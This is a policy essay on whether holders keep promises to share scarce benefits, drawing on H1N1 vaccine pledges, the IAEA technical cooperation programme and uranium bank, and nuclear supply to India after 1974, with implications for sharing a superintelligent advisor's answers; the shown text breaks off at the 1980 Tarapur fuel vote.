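# Do promises to share scarce scientific benefits hold? The nuclear, pandemic and genetic-resource record, and what it implies for a superintelligent advisor

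## What makes a promise to share believable

Benefit-sharing means giving others part of the goods, money, knowledge or services that a technology or resource yields. The holder is the party that controls the technology and decides whether others receive anything. It is usually a state and sometimes a company. Over more than seventy years, holders have promised to share nuclear know-how, influenza vaccine, the profits from plants and microbes, and COVID-19 vaccine.

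Promises to share now extend to AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes distributing AI resources and technologies as a way to win over states that are not at the forefront of development, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for investment in the infrastructure that more countries would need to run advanced systems. The most demanding promise would concern a superintelligent advisor, meaning an AI that answers questions far better than any human expert but does not act in the world itself. Its holder could promise to share its answers with everyone, such as how to cure a disease or make a cheaper fertiliser. No one has yet had to keep such a promise, so the evidence on whether to believe one has to come from older promises.

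### One pledge, six weeks apart

On 17 September 2009, during the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, the White House announced in *President Announces Plan to Expand Fight Against Global H1N1 Pandemic* (2009) that the United States was ready to give 10 percent of its vaccine supply to other countries through the World Health Organization (WHO). Eight other governments joined in. The United States had ordered 195 million doses, so its share came to nearly 20 million, according to *U.S. will donate 10% of swine flu vaccine to developing countries* (Los Angeles Times, 2009). The promise was easy to make then because health officials had just learned that one dose, instead of the planned two, would protect most adults, and the White House was confident of having enough vaccine for every American who wanted it.

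By 28 October, manufacturers had fallen behind, leaving the United States about 10 million doses short of the 40 million it had expected by the end of that month, the health-policy organisation KFF reported in *U.S. Won't Donate H1N1 Vaccine To Developing Countries…* (2009). Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, said that Americans at risk would have to get the vaccine before any was donated. She added, in AFP's *Americans first before US donates H1N1 flu vaccine* (2009), that the president had always intended to put the safety of the American people first.

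The September promise may have been sincere. The United States had given 15 million doses by July 2010, according to a WHO list that the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP published in *Non-vaccine aid for needy nations' pandemic response falls short* (2010). Most of the promised vaccine arrived, but late. The government and the president were the same in both months, though keeping the promise had come to require a greater sacrifice. From here on, "pressure" means a change that makes keeping a promise a sacrifice for the holder.

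### The commitment problem

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account, gives patents as one example. Before an invention exists, a government benefits from promising the inventor a monopoly, because the promise encourages investment in research. Once the invention exists, it is more efficient to cancel the monopoly and let everyone use the invention. Inventors can foresee this, and they will invest less if nothing stops the government from cancelling.

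Warnings have the same problem in reverse. A government may announce that it will not build levees on a flood plain, but people build houses there anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they are built.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every step. By the time the later decision arrives, the earlier behaviour that depended on it has already happened, and nothing makes the later policymaker take that behaviour into account. So even a sincere and far-sighted holder can still make a promise that others are right to doubt. Their remedy is a rule that binds the later decision in advance.

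Two decades earlier, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) had examined how people can bind themselves to a promise. It notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A firm that nobody can sue cannot borrow or sign a contract, because the other side has no way to hold it to its word. Its promises have value because it can be penalized for breaking them. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep even after keeping it has become a burden.

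Schelling also saw that if performance is hard to observe, or if a promise leaves room for judgement, the promiser can find a reading under which it has done nothing wrong. He cites an American plan of 1950 to reward Marshall Plan countries with larger aid allotments for sound policies. The plan was hard to believe because nobody had fixed the base allotments, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether the rewards were paid. The 2009 vaccine pledge was similarly difficult to break outright, and therefore difficult to rely on, because it promised a percentage of a supply that kept changing, to be handed over "as vaccine supplies become available", with no date. A later American statement from Ukraine, carried by the Kyiv Post, put the same 10 percent at 25 million doses.

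One of Schelling's remedies is to cut a large promise into small ones. Two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they take turns paying small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep going.

That works as long as both sides go on needing each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studied what happens when they don't. He asked why states fight when fighting destroys part of the prize and some peaceful division would leave both better off. Suppose a state is weak now but will soon be strong. To keep its rival from attacking today, it has to offer at least as much as the rival could win by fighting, and part of that offer is a promise to share later. But once the state is strong, it will not settle for less than it could take by force. The rival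 expects this, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

In Powell's model, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save. In the simplest version, with two patient states, war follows if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys and Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize (an invented figure), war follows when that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points.

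Benefit-sharing rarely ends in war, but the same problem arises. A country hands over virus samples or gives up a weapons programme in return for a share of later benefits. It does so while the holder of those benefits still needs its cooperation, but it is due to receive its share when the holder may no longer need that cooperation.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to powerful AI. They discuss an American pledge not to use such AI to threaten the survival of other nations, but the two difficulties they identify also apply to promises to share. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state that has gained enormous power may no longer care about penalties that look heavy today. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people who decide, or their aims, may have changed by then, so even good evidence of present intentions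 can become outdated.

### A rule for when the holder delivers

Much of this fits into one line. The holder delivers if

*C* < *L* + *R* + *F*

where *C* is the net cost of delivering, *L* the legal penalty for failing to, *R* the value of the reputation lost, and *F* the value of the future cooperation that others would withdraw. The right-hand side borrows from the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, whose book *How International Law Works* (2008) explains why selfish states often comply with the law. As the political scientist Thompson summarises it, they fear that others will stop complying in turn, they fear punishment, and they need to look trustworthy to find partners later.

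Suppose, using invented numbers, that a holder who breaks its promise loses 10 in legal penalties, 20 in reputation and 20 in cooperation, for a total of 50. It delivers in normal times, when it loses only 10 by delivering, but not in a shortage, when it would lose 100. If production then recovers and the loss from delivering falls to 40, the holder delivers some months late, which is roughly what the United States did in 2009 and 2010.

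Suppose a shortage comes one year in five, and the holder keeps its promise in the other four. Its record looks good, but if the shortage is worldwide, the holder fails in the year when the recipients most need the goods. A long run of kept promises in calm years is very little evidence of what the holder will do in a shortage, because in calm years even a penalty of 11 would have been enough to make it share.

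Raising the total penalty above 100 would make the promise in this example believable, and so would bringing the cost of delivery below 50, for instance by building spare factory capacity or shipping goods before a shortage starts. Patell and Guest discuss one way to raise the penalty, in which a state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. However, a holder who foresees a penalty of 100 may decline to promise anything.

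The rule is crude because it treats a government as a single decision-maker, when a health ministry, a court and a manufacturer may want different things. It also leaves out officials who keep promises because they think they should. *C* should account for some of the gains from sharing. The White House argued in 2009 that vaccinating people abroad would also save lives at home, a benefit that lowers *C*.

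The penalties are also weaker than a single number suggests, especially when a holder has made a promise to the whole world. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, notes that Guzman regards reciprocity and retaliation as weak tools in treaties with many parties. That leaves mainly reputation, which Guzman treats as a major cause of compliance, perhaps the main one, according to Brewster's essay on the limits of that idea. But reputation may be the wrong thing to rely on when the holder has overwhelming power. States punish a bad reputation by refusing later deals, as Patell and Guest point out, and a state far more powerful than the others may not want those deals.

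### Shortage, security fear and lost profit

Pressure comes in three forms, and the rule gives a reason to expect different behaviour under each.

A shortage at home raises the cost of delivery steeply but for a limited time. The likely result is delay.

Security fear is the worry that the thing shared will strengthen an enemy. The fear may not fade, and ordinary penalties may not outweigh it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the balance of incentives once a state believes its survival is at stake. Research on military alliances gives weaker support for the same view. Nieman and Gibler report on the site Political Violence at a Glance that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments in riskier surroundings. A holder with this fear would probably withdraw its offer or put new conditions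 on what it had offered freely.

Companies are mostly the ones that stand to lose profit by sharing. Of the pressures to break a promise to share, contracts handle this one best, because damages and profits are both sums of money. A company facing it has more reason to interpret the promise narrowly, or to arrange its business so that the promise never applies, than to break it openly.

How much freedom a holder has also depends on the type of good. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, as with a dose of vaccine, and non-rival if it doesn't, as with the recipe for the vaccine. It is excludable if the holder can shut others out, as the owner of a secret recipe can. Shortage affects the sharing of rival goods, while the other two pressures can lead a holder to withhold a non-rival good just as easily, provided it is excludable.

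### Announced, contracted, delivered, on time, usable

A promise to share has five stages: someone announces it, the parties put it into a contract, the goods arrive, they arrive on time, and the recipients can use them. People who disagree about whether a holder kept its promise are often looking at different stages.

The 2009 vaccine donations show how far deliveries can fall short of promises. Donors announced about 200 million doses, and WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010) listed "pledged" and "committed" doses separately. By 18 June 2010, signed agreements covered 118.6 million doses and 37.87 million had reached recipient countries, according to *WHO: Donated H1N1 vaccine supplied to 56 countries* (Roos, 2010). Deliveries had reached 78 million by November, according to WHO archives examined in *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?*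 (Porter, Goldin and colleagues, 2020). WHO had no vaccine to send until more than seven months after it declared the pandemic, and every dose arrived after the first peak of disease.

Use also fell, from 83 percent of the doses that arrived in the earliest period to 48 percent of those that arrived after the pandemic had ended. These figures cover only 61 of the 77 recipient countries, and the typical country's rate did not differ significantly between periods. The donors were not responsible for all of this loss, since Porter and colleagues count 44 recipient countries with regulatory delays of their own, and the pandemic had turned out mild. Comparing the size of such gaps across all the cases requires a consistent measure.

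### Why these cases, and how far they reach

Nuclear technology, influenza vaccine, genetic resources and COVID-19 vaccine are useful cases to compare because in each a few holders controlled something that many others wanted, promised publicly to share it, and then came under pressure. The pressure came mainly from security fears in the nuclear case, lost profit in the genetic one, and shortage in the two vaccine cases. The promises also range from a line in a press release to a treaty or a signed contract, so comparing them may show whether legal form matters. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) similarly drew lessons for AI from five security agreements, including that such agreements use benefit-sharing to attract members.

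A few cases can show that something happens and how. One signed contract that failed in a shortage is enough to refute the claim that contracts always hold. But a few cases can't establish how often promises are kept, and even large samples struggle to do so. Scholars of military alliances have two centuries of data on promises that came due in war, yet their estimates of the share honoured range from 50 percent in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) to about two-thirds in Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, and about 75 percent in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), depending on the data and coding rules. States also tend to make costly promises when they already expect to keep them, so a good record partly reflects which promises they chose to make.

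These results are harder to apply to a superintelligent advisor because none of the historical holders outgrew its need for other countries in the way that Patell and Guest fear. If ordinary penalties failed to hold an ordinary state to its word during a vaccine shortage, they would probably do worse against a far stronger one, and even a promise that did hold in 2009 or 2021 is less reassuring than it looks. However, an advisor's answers may be easier to share than vaccines, because a country that gives away a dose has one fewer at home but can share a written answer and still have it.

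## Atoms for Peace and the technical cooperation programme of the IAEA

The oldest of these promises dates from 8 December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their atomic material to the rest of the world. That plan was never carried out. A modest aid programme developed instead, and governments have paid for it more reliably than one would expect of a voluntarily funded programme.

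### The pool Eisenhower proposed

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It can fuel a reactor or, if pure enough, a bomb. In 1953 only a handful of countries could produce it. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) asked those countries' governments to make "joint contributions from their stockpiles" to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in agriculture and medicine, and especially to generate electricity in regions short of power. He also offered to submit to Congress a plan to assure researchers worldwide of all the material their experiments needed.

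The proposal was also a disarmament measure, since material in the pool could no longer go into weapons. It required less of the United States than it would have a few years earlier. Eisenhower told the Assembly that the American monopoly had ended and that other countries would eventually learn what several already knew.

Eisenhower gave no quantities or dates. Governments would contribute "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", the first amounts would be small, and private talks would settle each country's share. As with the Marshall Plan rewards that Schelling criticised, nobody could have shown afterwards that a government had fallen short.

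David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) reports that by the time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, the United States had offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, while the Soviet Union had offered 50 and Britain 20. Few countries asked for any. Japan did request fuel for a research reactor, and in 1959 it received three tonnes of Canadian natural uranium through the Agency. Although the largest holder was willing to contribute, the IAEA never became a major supplier, mostly because countries could get the same material more easily elsewhere.

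### A broker with inspectors

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, kept little of the bank Eisenhower had described. Article III authorises the Agency to act "as an intermediary" when one member supplies another with services, materials or equipment. Under Article IX, members may hand over fissile material in whatever quantities "they deem advisable". Members should also share information they judge helpful. Countries that receive help, by contrast, must give the Agency all the scientific information they develop with that help.

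The Statute also created safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Eisenhower had thought it a great virtue of his plan that it could begin without a worldwide inspection system, but the Agency became far better known for its inspections than for what it supplied.

Most nuclear supply bypassed the IAEA. The United States signed its first Atoms for Peace agreement with Turkey in 1955, two years before the IAEA existed, and dozens of other countries followed. Direct deals suited recipients because they could get a reactor, fuel and training for their engineers from one partner. They suited suppliers because they could choose whom to help and on what conditions, whereas under the IAEA's Statute a member that gave material to the Agency had no right to choose the project that would use it. Suppliers could also tighten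 their terms later, as several did after India's 1974 nuclear test.

### What Article IV obliges suppliers to do

Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology legally binding. It was part of what countries without nuclear weapons got in return for agreeing never to acquire them and to accept safeguards.

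Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect the treaty's ban on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. It also requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, with due consideration for the needs of developing regions.

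Suppliers therefore have a legal duty to cooperate, but the treaty doesn't specify how much they must provide, by when, or to whom. A government that refuses to sell a reactor to one country can cite its cooperation with twenty others as evidence that it complies.

The sharpest dispute is over enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Iran says its inalienable right covers enrichment, while American governments have replied that the treaty mentions no right to enrich. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner, in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), argues that the treaty gives non-proliferation and peaceful use equal weight, but that the nuclear powers have put non-proliferation first.

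Part of the trouble is that Article IV protects a country's freedom to develop nuclear technology better than it secures delivery. Its broadly worded "inalienable right" helps a country that develops enrichment by itself, under safeguards and without seeking a weapon, much more than one that wants to buy centrifuges. "Facilitate" is a weak basis for a duty to supply, and Article I forbids the nuclear powers from helping anyone else build a bomb.

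Developing countries have never been content with that. They negotiate at the IAEA as the Group of 77 and China. At the June meeting of the Board of Governors, the group called the transfer of nuclear technology the Agency's main statutory function and said that concern for nuclear security should not hamper it (G-77 and China, 2026).

### How a state gets a project

Technical cooperation is the IAEA's programme of training, equipment and expert advice for peaceful nuclear uses. It runs in two-year cycles, and governments have to apply long before a cycle starts. For 2028–2029, the IAEA asked for a "Programme Note" on each proposed project by 31 May 2026. It advised governments to use their previous allocation as a guide to what they could request.

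Under the Agency's rules, the requesting government decides what kind of help it wants. G-77 and China (2025) asked the IAEA to state this principle explicitly in future programmes. Agency staff and the government then develop the government's outline into a full project. In November, the Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee reviews the whole programme and recommends it to the Board of Governors, which approves it. Recipients accept safeguards on a project if the Board requires them.

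The recipient also pays part of the cost of a national project, normally 5 percent. Work can begin only after the Agency has received at least half of this payment, as its Director General reminded the Board in November 2021 (IAEA, 2021). The Agency then sends experts, places trainees and buys equipment. Internal evaluators found that projects systematically run behind schedule, mainly because procurement is slow.

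Most of the remaining money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, sets a yearly target for the Fund, and a published scale gives each member's share, which is voluntary. Donors can also give "extrabudgetary" money, usually for projects of their choice. If the Board approves part of a project that the Fund can't cover, that part is listed in the programme with a footnote and stays unfunded until a donor pays for it.

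### What governments have paid

The rate of attainment is the amount members paid into the Fund divided by the year's target. The figures up to 2024 come from the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The 2025 target comes from the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024), and the G-77 and China reported the 2025 rate.

| Year | Target (€ million) | Paid (€ million) | Rate of attainment |
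|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 93.5% |
| 2017 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 98.7% |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 92.6% |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.4 | 92.4% |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 97.7% |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.0% |
| 2025 | 98.0 | about 97.6 | 99.6% |
| 2026 | 98.0 | year not closed | 94% assumed in planning |

From 2015 to 2024, members paid about €828 million of the €869 million targeted, or 95 percent. The rate never fell below 92 percent, even in the first year of COVID-19, and in 2025 it was higher than in any of the previous ten years.

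That is an impressive record for a voluntary fund. Governments may give partly because they treat the payment almost as a bill. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* (2025) lists 3.93 million Canadian dollars as a "voluntary assessed contribution", paid so that Canada meets its "financial obligations". The IAEA also publishes each country's share next to what it paid, so anyone can see who fell short, whereas Eisenhower's pool had no such figures.

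In 2024, 111 of the 177 members on the scale paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Most of those 50 had tiny shares, but Spain paid nothing towards a share of nearly €2 million. The Fund fell €4.8 million short that year. Cameroon paid more than five times its share.

Compulsory dues to the IAEA have lately caused more trouble than the voluntary Fund. In November 2025 the EU (2025) responded to the Director General's warning of a serious cash shortage caused by members' late dues. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published by the Asia-Pacific security network APLN. In 2024 each paid 98.6 percent of its share of the voluntary Fund.

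The comparison makes the dues look a little worse than it should, because they came to €423 million in the IAEA's 2024 accounts, several times the size of the Fund. Unpaid dues also remain a debt, unlike unpaid voluntary shares. Still, making the dues compulsory was evidently not enough to get them paid on time.

The Fund's high rate of attainment looks less generous compared with the work the Fund is supposed to pay for. Members negotiate the target among themselves, and those who will pay most have a reason to keep it low. The target stays at €98 million for 2027, according to the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). That is 16 percent more than in 2016, but euro-area consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since then.

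Members had almost fully met their funding target, but the target was too small to cover the programme they approved. In the 2025 budget talks, G-77 and China (2025) put the unfunded parts of projects at almost 60 percent of the Fund that year. For 2026, the unfunded parts came to €69.3 million, while the committee expected to recommend about €100.7 million of funded work. Roughly two-fifths of the programme therefore had no funding when it went to the Board.

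Voluntary funding also makes planning difficult. By the end of October 2025 the Fund had received 72 percent of that year's target, and nearly all of the rest arrived in the last two months. The 2026 programme therefore assumes that 94 percent of the target will arrive. Extrabudgetary gifts vary much more. They rose from €12.3 million in 2019 to €44.1 million in 2020, then fell to €23.5 million in 2021. New gifts fell in 2025, and so did the programme's total new resources, despite the Fund's record year.

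### Flies, water and medicine

The IAEA told its Board that the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, mostly in health and nutrition, followed by food and agriculture. A count of countries doesn't show whether the help worked, but some projects have results that outsiders can check.

One of the programme's clearest successes comes from Zanzibar, where tsetse flies infected cattle with a wasting disease. An IAEA-backed team bred male flies, sterilised them with radiation and released more than eight million from aircraft over the island of Unguja between 1994 and 1997. Wild females that mated with them produced no young. Vreysen and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Economic Entomology* in 2000 that the fly was gone from the island. The evidence is unusually good because traps would have kept catching flies if the method had failed.

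The evidence on water is weaker. Isotopes in groundwater can show how old it is and whether rain still replenishes it. Chad, Egypt, Libya and Sudan used such measurements in an IAEA project on the Nubian Sandstone aquifer, which they share, and in 2013 they signed a plan to manage it together. The plan uses knowledge the four countries previously lacked, but the signing doesn't prove that any of them now pumps less water.

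Starting in 2020, the Agency sent equipment for detecting the COVID-19 virus to more than 120 countries. Donors paid for much of it by increasing their extrabudgetary contributions that year. Sharing grew in this case even though the donors were short of tests at home, but the sums were tiny compared with what rich countries spent on their own testing.

The Agency's cancer initiative, Rays of Hope, began in 2022 and now has 18 "anchor centres" that help build skills in their regions. The G-77 and China praised it in a set of statements in June 2026, where they also mentioned countries that still have no radiotherapy.

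The programme's overall effectiveness is harder to judge. The G-77 and China cited an internal finding that some projects succeed as pilots but then fail to spread, and asked for an evaluation of every project's effects.

### Too little help, or the wrong kind

The programme's resources in 2024, including gifts, totalled €135 million, an average of less than €0.9 million for each country or territory it supported, while a large power reactor costs billions.

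So the programme could never have delivered the abundant electricity that Eisenhower proposed for poor regions. Its largest areas of spending in 2025 were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security, according to the EU's statement to the Board of Governors (2026). Donors aren't solely responsible for the focus on areas other than power, because recipients choose their own projects and many want radiotherapy more than a reactor. But a government that knows roughly how much it will get has little reason to request a bigger project.

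Other critics think the programme has shared too much. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested whether technical cooperation makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, from projects in fields such as medicine and farming. They found that fuel-cycle help was a statistically significant and substantial factor in countries' decisions to seek weapons since 1972.

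The mechanism is plausible because an engineer who learns to handle reactor fuel learns part of what a weapons programme needs. But the causation could run the other way. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle training, years before outsiders could date the start of its weapons programme. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons since 1972, so a handful of them can strongly affect the result.

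Nicholas Miller gives a broader reply in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that civilian programmes increase a country's technical capacity to build a bomb, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller studied national energy programmes, so his evidence doesn't directly refute a finding about IAEA training. It does weaken the inference that a country that gained useful skills will use them for a bomb.

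If Brown and Kaplow are right, the danger lies in a part of the programme that the Board can restrict without ending work such as tsetse fly control. The Board did this with Iran because of security fears. In November 2006 it set aside Iran's request for help with a reactor at Arak whose design was well suited to producing plutonium. The next month the UN Security Council limited the Agency's cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. In March 2007 the Board cut back 22 of Iran's 55 projects, but the Agency continued to cooperate with Iran on others.

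### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

More than half a century after Eisenhower's speech, the IAEA acquired its own stock of nuclear material. The stock is low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power reactor but is not enriched enough for a bomb. It is meant to reassure countries that buy their fuel abroad. If they fear that a supplier might cut them off, they have a reason to build enrichment plants, which could later make bomb material.

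The Board approved the uranium bank in December 2010. Donors, including the United States, the EU, Kazakhstan and the private American Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave $150 million, which NucNet reported was enough to cover twenty years of estimated costs. The uranium reached a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, in two IAEA shipments in October and December 2019, nine years after approval. The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. More than 400 power reactors operate worldwide, so the bank could help one or two customers in trouble but could not relieve a general shortage.

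A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant and it can't get fuel any other way, whether on the market or from another state. The Director General decides whether a request meets criteria that the IAEA's Board fixed in advance. The buyer must be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. It must also be in good standing under the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. A country that suppliers have cut off because they suspect it of seeking a bomb would probably not qualify.

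Within those limits, the design handles the commitment problem well. The donors paid before any crisis, and the IAEA owns and controls the uranium, so a supplier that changes its mind can't take it back. The arrangement still depends partly on others. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China to move the material. A buyer also needs a manufacturer to turn the uranium, which the bank stores as a chemical compound, into finished fuel.

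The IAEA's fuel bank does not settle the argument over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA has stated that the bank does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel plants, so a country that buys from it keeps those rights.

No country has announced a purchase from the IAEA's uranium bank. The bank may have reassured governments that would otherwise have worried about their fuel supply, or the commercial market may have worked well enough that nobody needed it. The IAEA has not yet shown that it can deliver uranium to a customer whose supplier wants to cut it off.

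## How nuclear suppliers withdrew after India's 1974 test

India has experienced the kind of cut-off that the uranium bank is meant to cover. In 1963 the United States promised in writing to fuel a nuclear power station at Tarapur for as long as the station was expected to run. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers began to withdraw from India and to tighten their terms even for countries that had not tested one. They returned in 2008, although India had by then carried out a second round of tests and still had not joined the NPT.

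### A reactor for peaceful purposes only

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. Canada paid for the design and foreign equipment and trained the staff, while India provided the site, labour and local materials, according to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). Under the agreement, the reactor was to be used only for peaceful purposes. The United States sold India the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

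A reactor of this type turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which India could extract in a plant it had built itself. Neither Canada nor the United States had a right to inspect what India did with that plutonium. The heavy water contract limited India to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", words that the U.S. State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi.

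None of this wording settled whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. That was an open question in 1960, because the United States was itself studying the use of nuclear explosives to dig harbours and canals. The NPT later promised its members a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions.

By 1970 American officials had decided that using CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful nuclear explosive would break the contract. They argued in a telegram that nobody can distinguish the technology of such an explosive from that of a weapon. The United States told India this in November 1970. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to build weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to declassified papers reported by Firstpost. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned in October 1971 that an explosion would force Canada to reassess its cooperation.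 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, dismissed the concern as "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *India, Pakistan and the Middle East*.

So at least two and a half years before the test, all three governments knew they disagreed about what India had promised, but none of them rewrote the agreements.

### The test and the suppliers' club

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no agreement.

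The first American assessment was mild. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) wrote that the United States had "a problem" with India because of the 1970 warning, but that India had never accepted the American interpretation. He checked Indian officials' public statements on nuclear explosives and found "no dissimulation".

Canada reacted more strongly. According to The Statesman, it immediately suspended nuclear cooperation and stopped all other aid except food, fertiliser and debt relief. The two governments negotiated for two years over tighter safeguards, and when the talks failed, Canada ended the nuclear relationship in May 1976, according to Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*, a history written for an anti-nuclear group. India finished a half-built Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan without Canada's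 help.

One supplier's withdrawal achieves little if another will sell the same equipment, so Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, set out to bring the main exporters together. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) shows that this effort depended heavily on France. France had refused to sign the NPT and might have undercut the other exporters by selling without safeguards. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide only by consensus.

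The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Under the main terms of its first guidelines, agreed in autumn 1975, members would export items on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards and would consult one another about sensitive sales. They would also show restraint in selling technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

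The guidelines had no legal force, and France blocked a stricter rule requiring buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their peaceful nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. The members adopted that rule in 1992, after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

### What the United States guaranteed at Tarapur

The Tarapur agreement was much more exact than the CIRUS papers. Under the text printed in the U.S. Congress' *International Agreements for Cooperation*, the American Atomic Energy Commission "will sell" and India "will purchase" all the enriched uranium the station needs. The agreement set a ceiling of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235 and a term of thirty years, to cover construction and about 25 years of operation. India promised to run Tarapur on no other enriched fuel, to accept safeguards there, and to use nothing it received under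 the agreement for atomic weapons or any other military purpose.

India first planned a station that ran on natural uranium, but it let American companies bid with enriched-uranium designs because one of them asked. The two lowest bids were American. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that the fuel clause carried out a new policy of assuring foreign operators a long-term supply. This assurance helped to sell the reactors. Once India had built them, it depended on the seller to keep its promise, just as Kydland and Prescott's inventor depends on the government to grant the patent it promised.

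The United States could suspend or terminate the agreement if India broke the safeguards and peaceful-use guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. Those guarantees covered the material and equipment supplied for Tarapur, but not CIRUS.

### A law passed fifteen years later

After the 1974 test, the United States asked India to confirm that it would use Tarapur's fuel only at Tarapur, and India did. Fuel shipments continued, though with growing delays.

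On 10 March 1978 President Jimmy Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, from approving fuel for a country without nuclear weapons unless that country had accepted full-scope safeguards. India had accepted safeguards at Tarapur but refused them at the facilities it had built itself, saying it would accept them when every other country did, including the nuclear powers.

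The Act allowed a grace period. The new condition applied to any licence application filed more than eighteen months after the signing (after 10 September 1979), and to earlier applications if the first export "would occur" at least 24 months after it (on or after 10 March 1980). The American authorities received applications for two yearly shipments to Tarapur, together about 38 tons, in September 1978 and August 1979. Both arrived before the first date, but the authorities were still considering them when the second passed.

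The NRC decided unanimously on 16 May 1980 that it could not issue the licences, because no fuel had left by the second deadline. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), State Department lawyers replied that both shipments had been planned for before March 1980 and that the American government had caused the whole delay. The first application had waited twenty months. If the NRC was right, the United States could avoid its guarantee by delaying the paperwork.

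India felt the effects well before the ruling. By September 1978 it was running Tarapur below capacity to save fuel, and by August 1979 its stock of fresh fuel was almost gone.

### The vote on 38 tons

Carter overruled the NRC on 19 June 1980, as the Act allowed. Congress then had sixty days of session to block the shipment, but only if both chambers voted against it.

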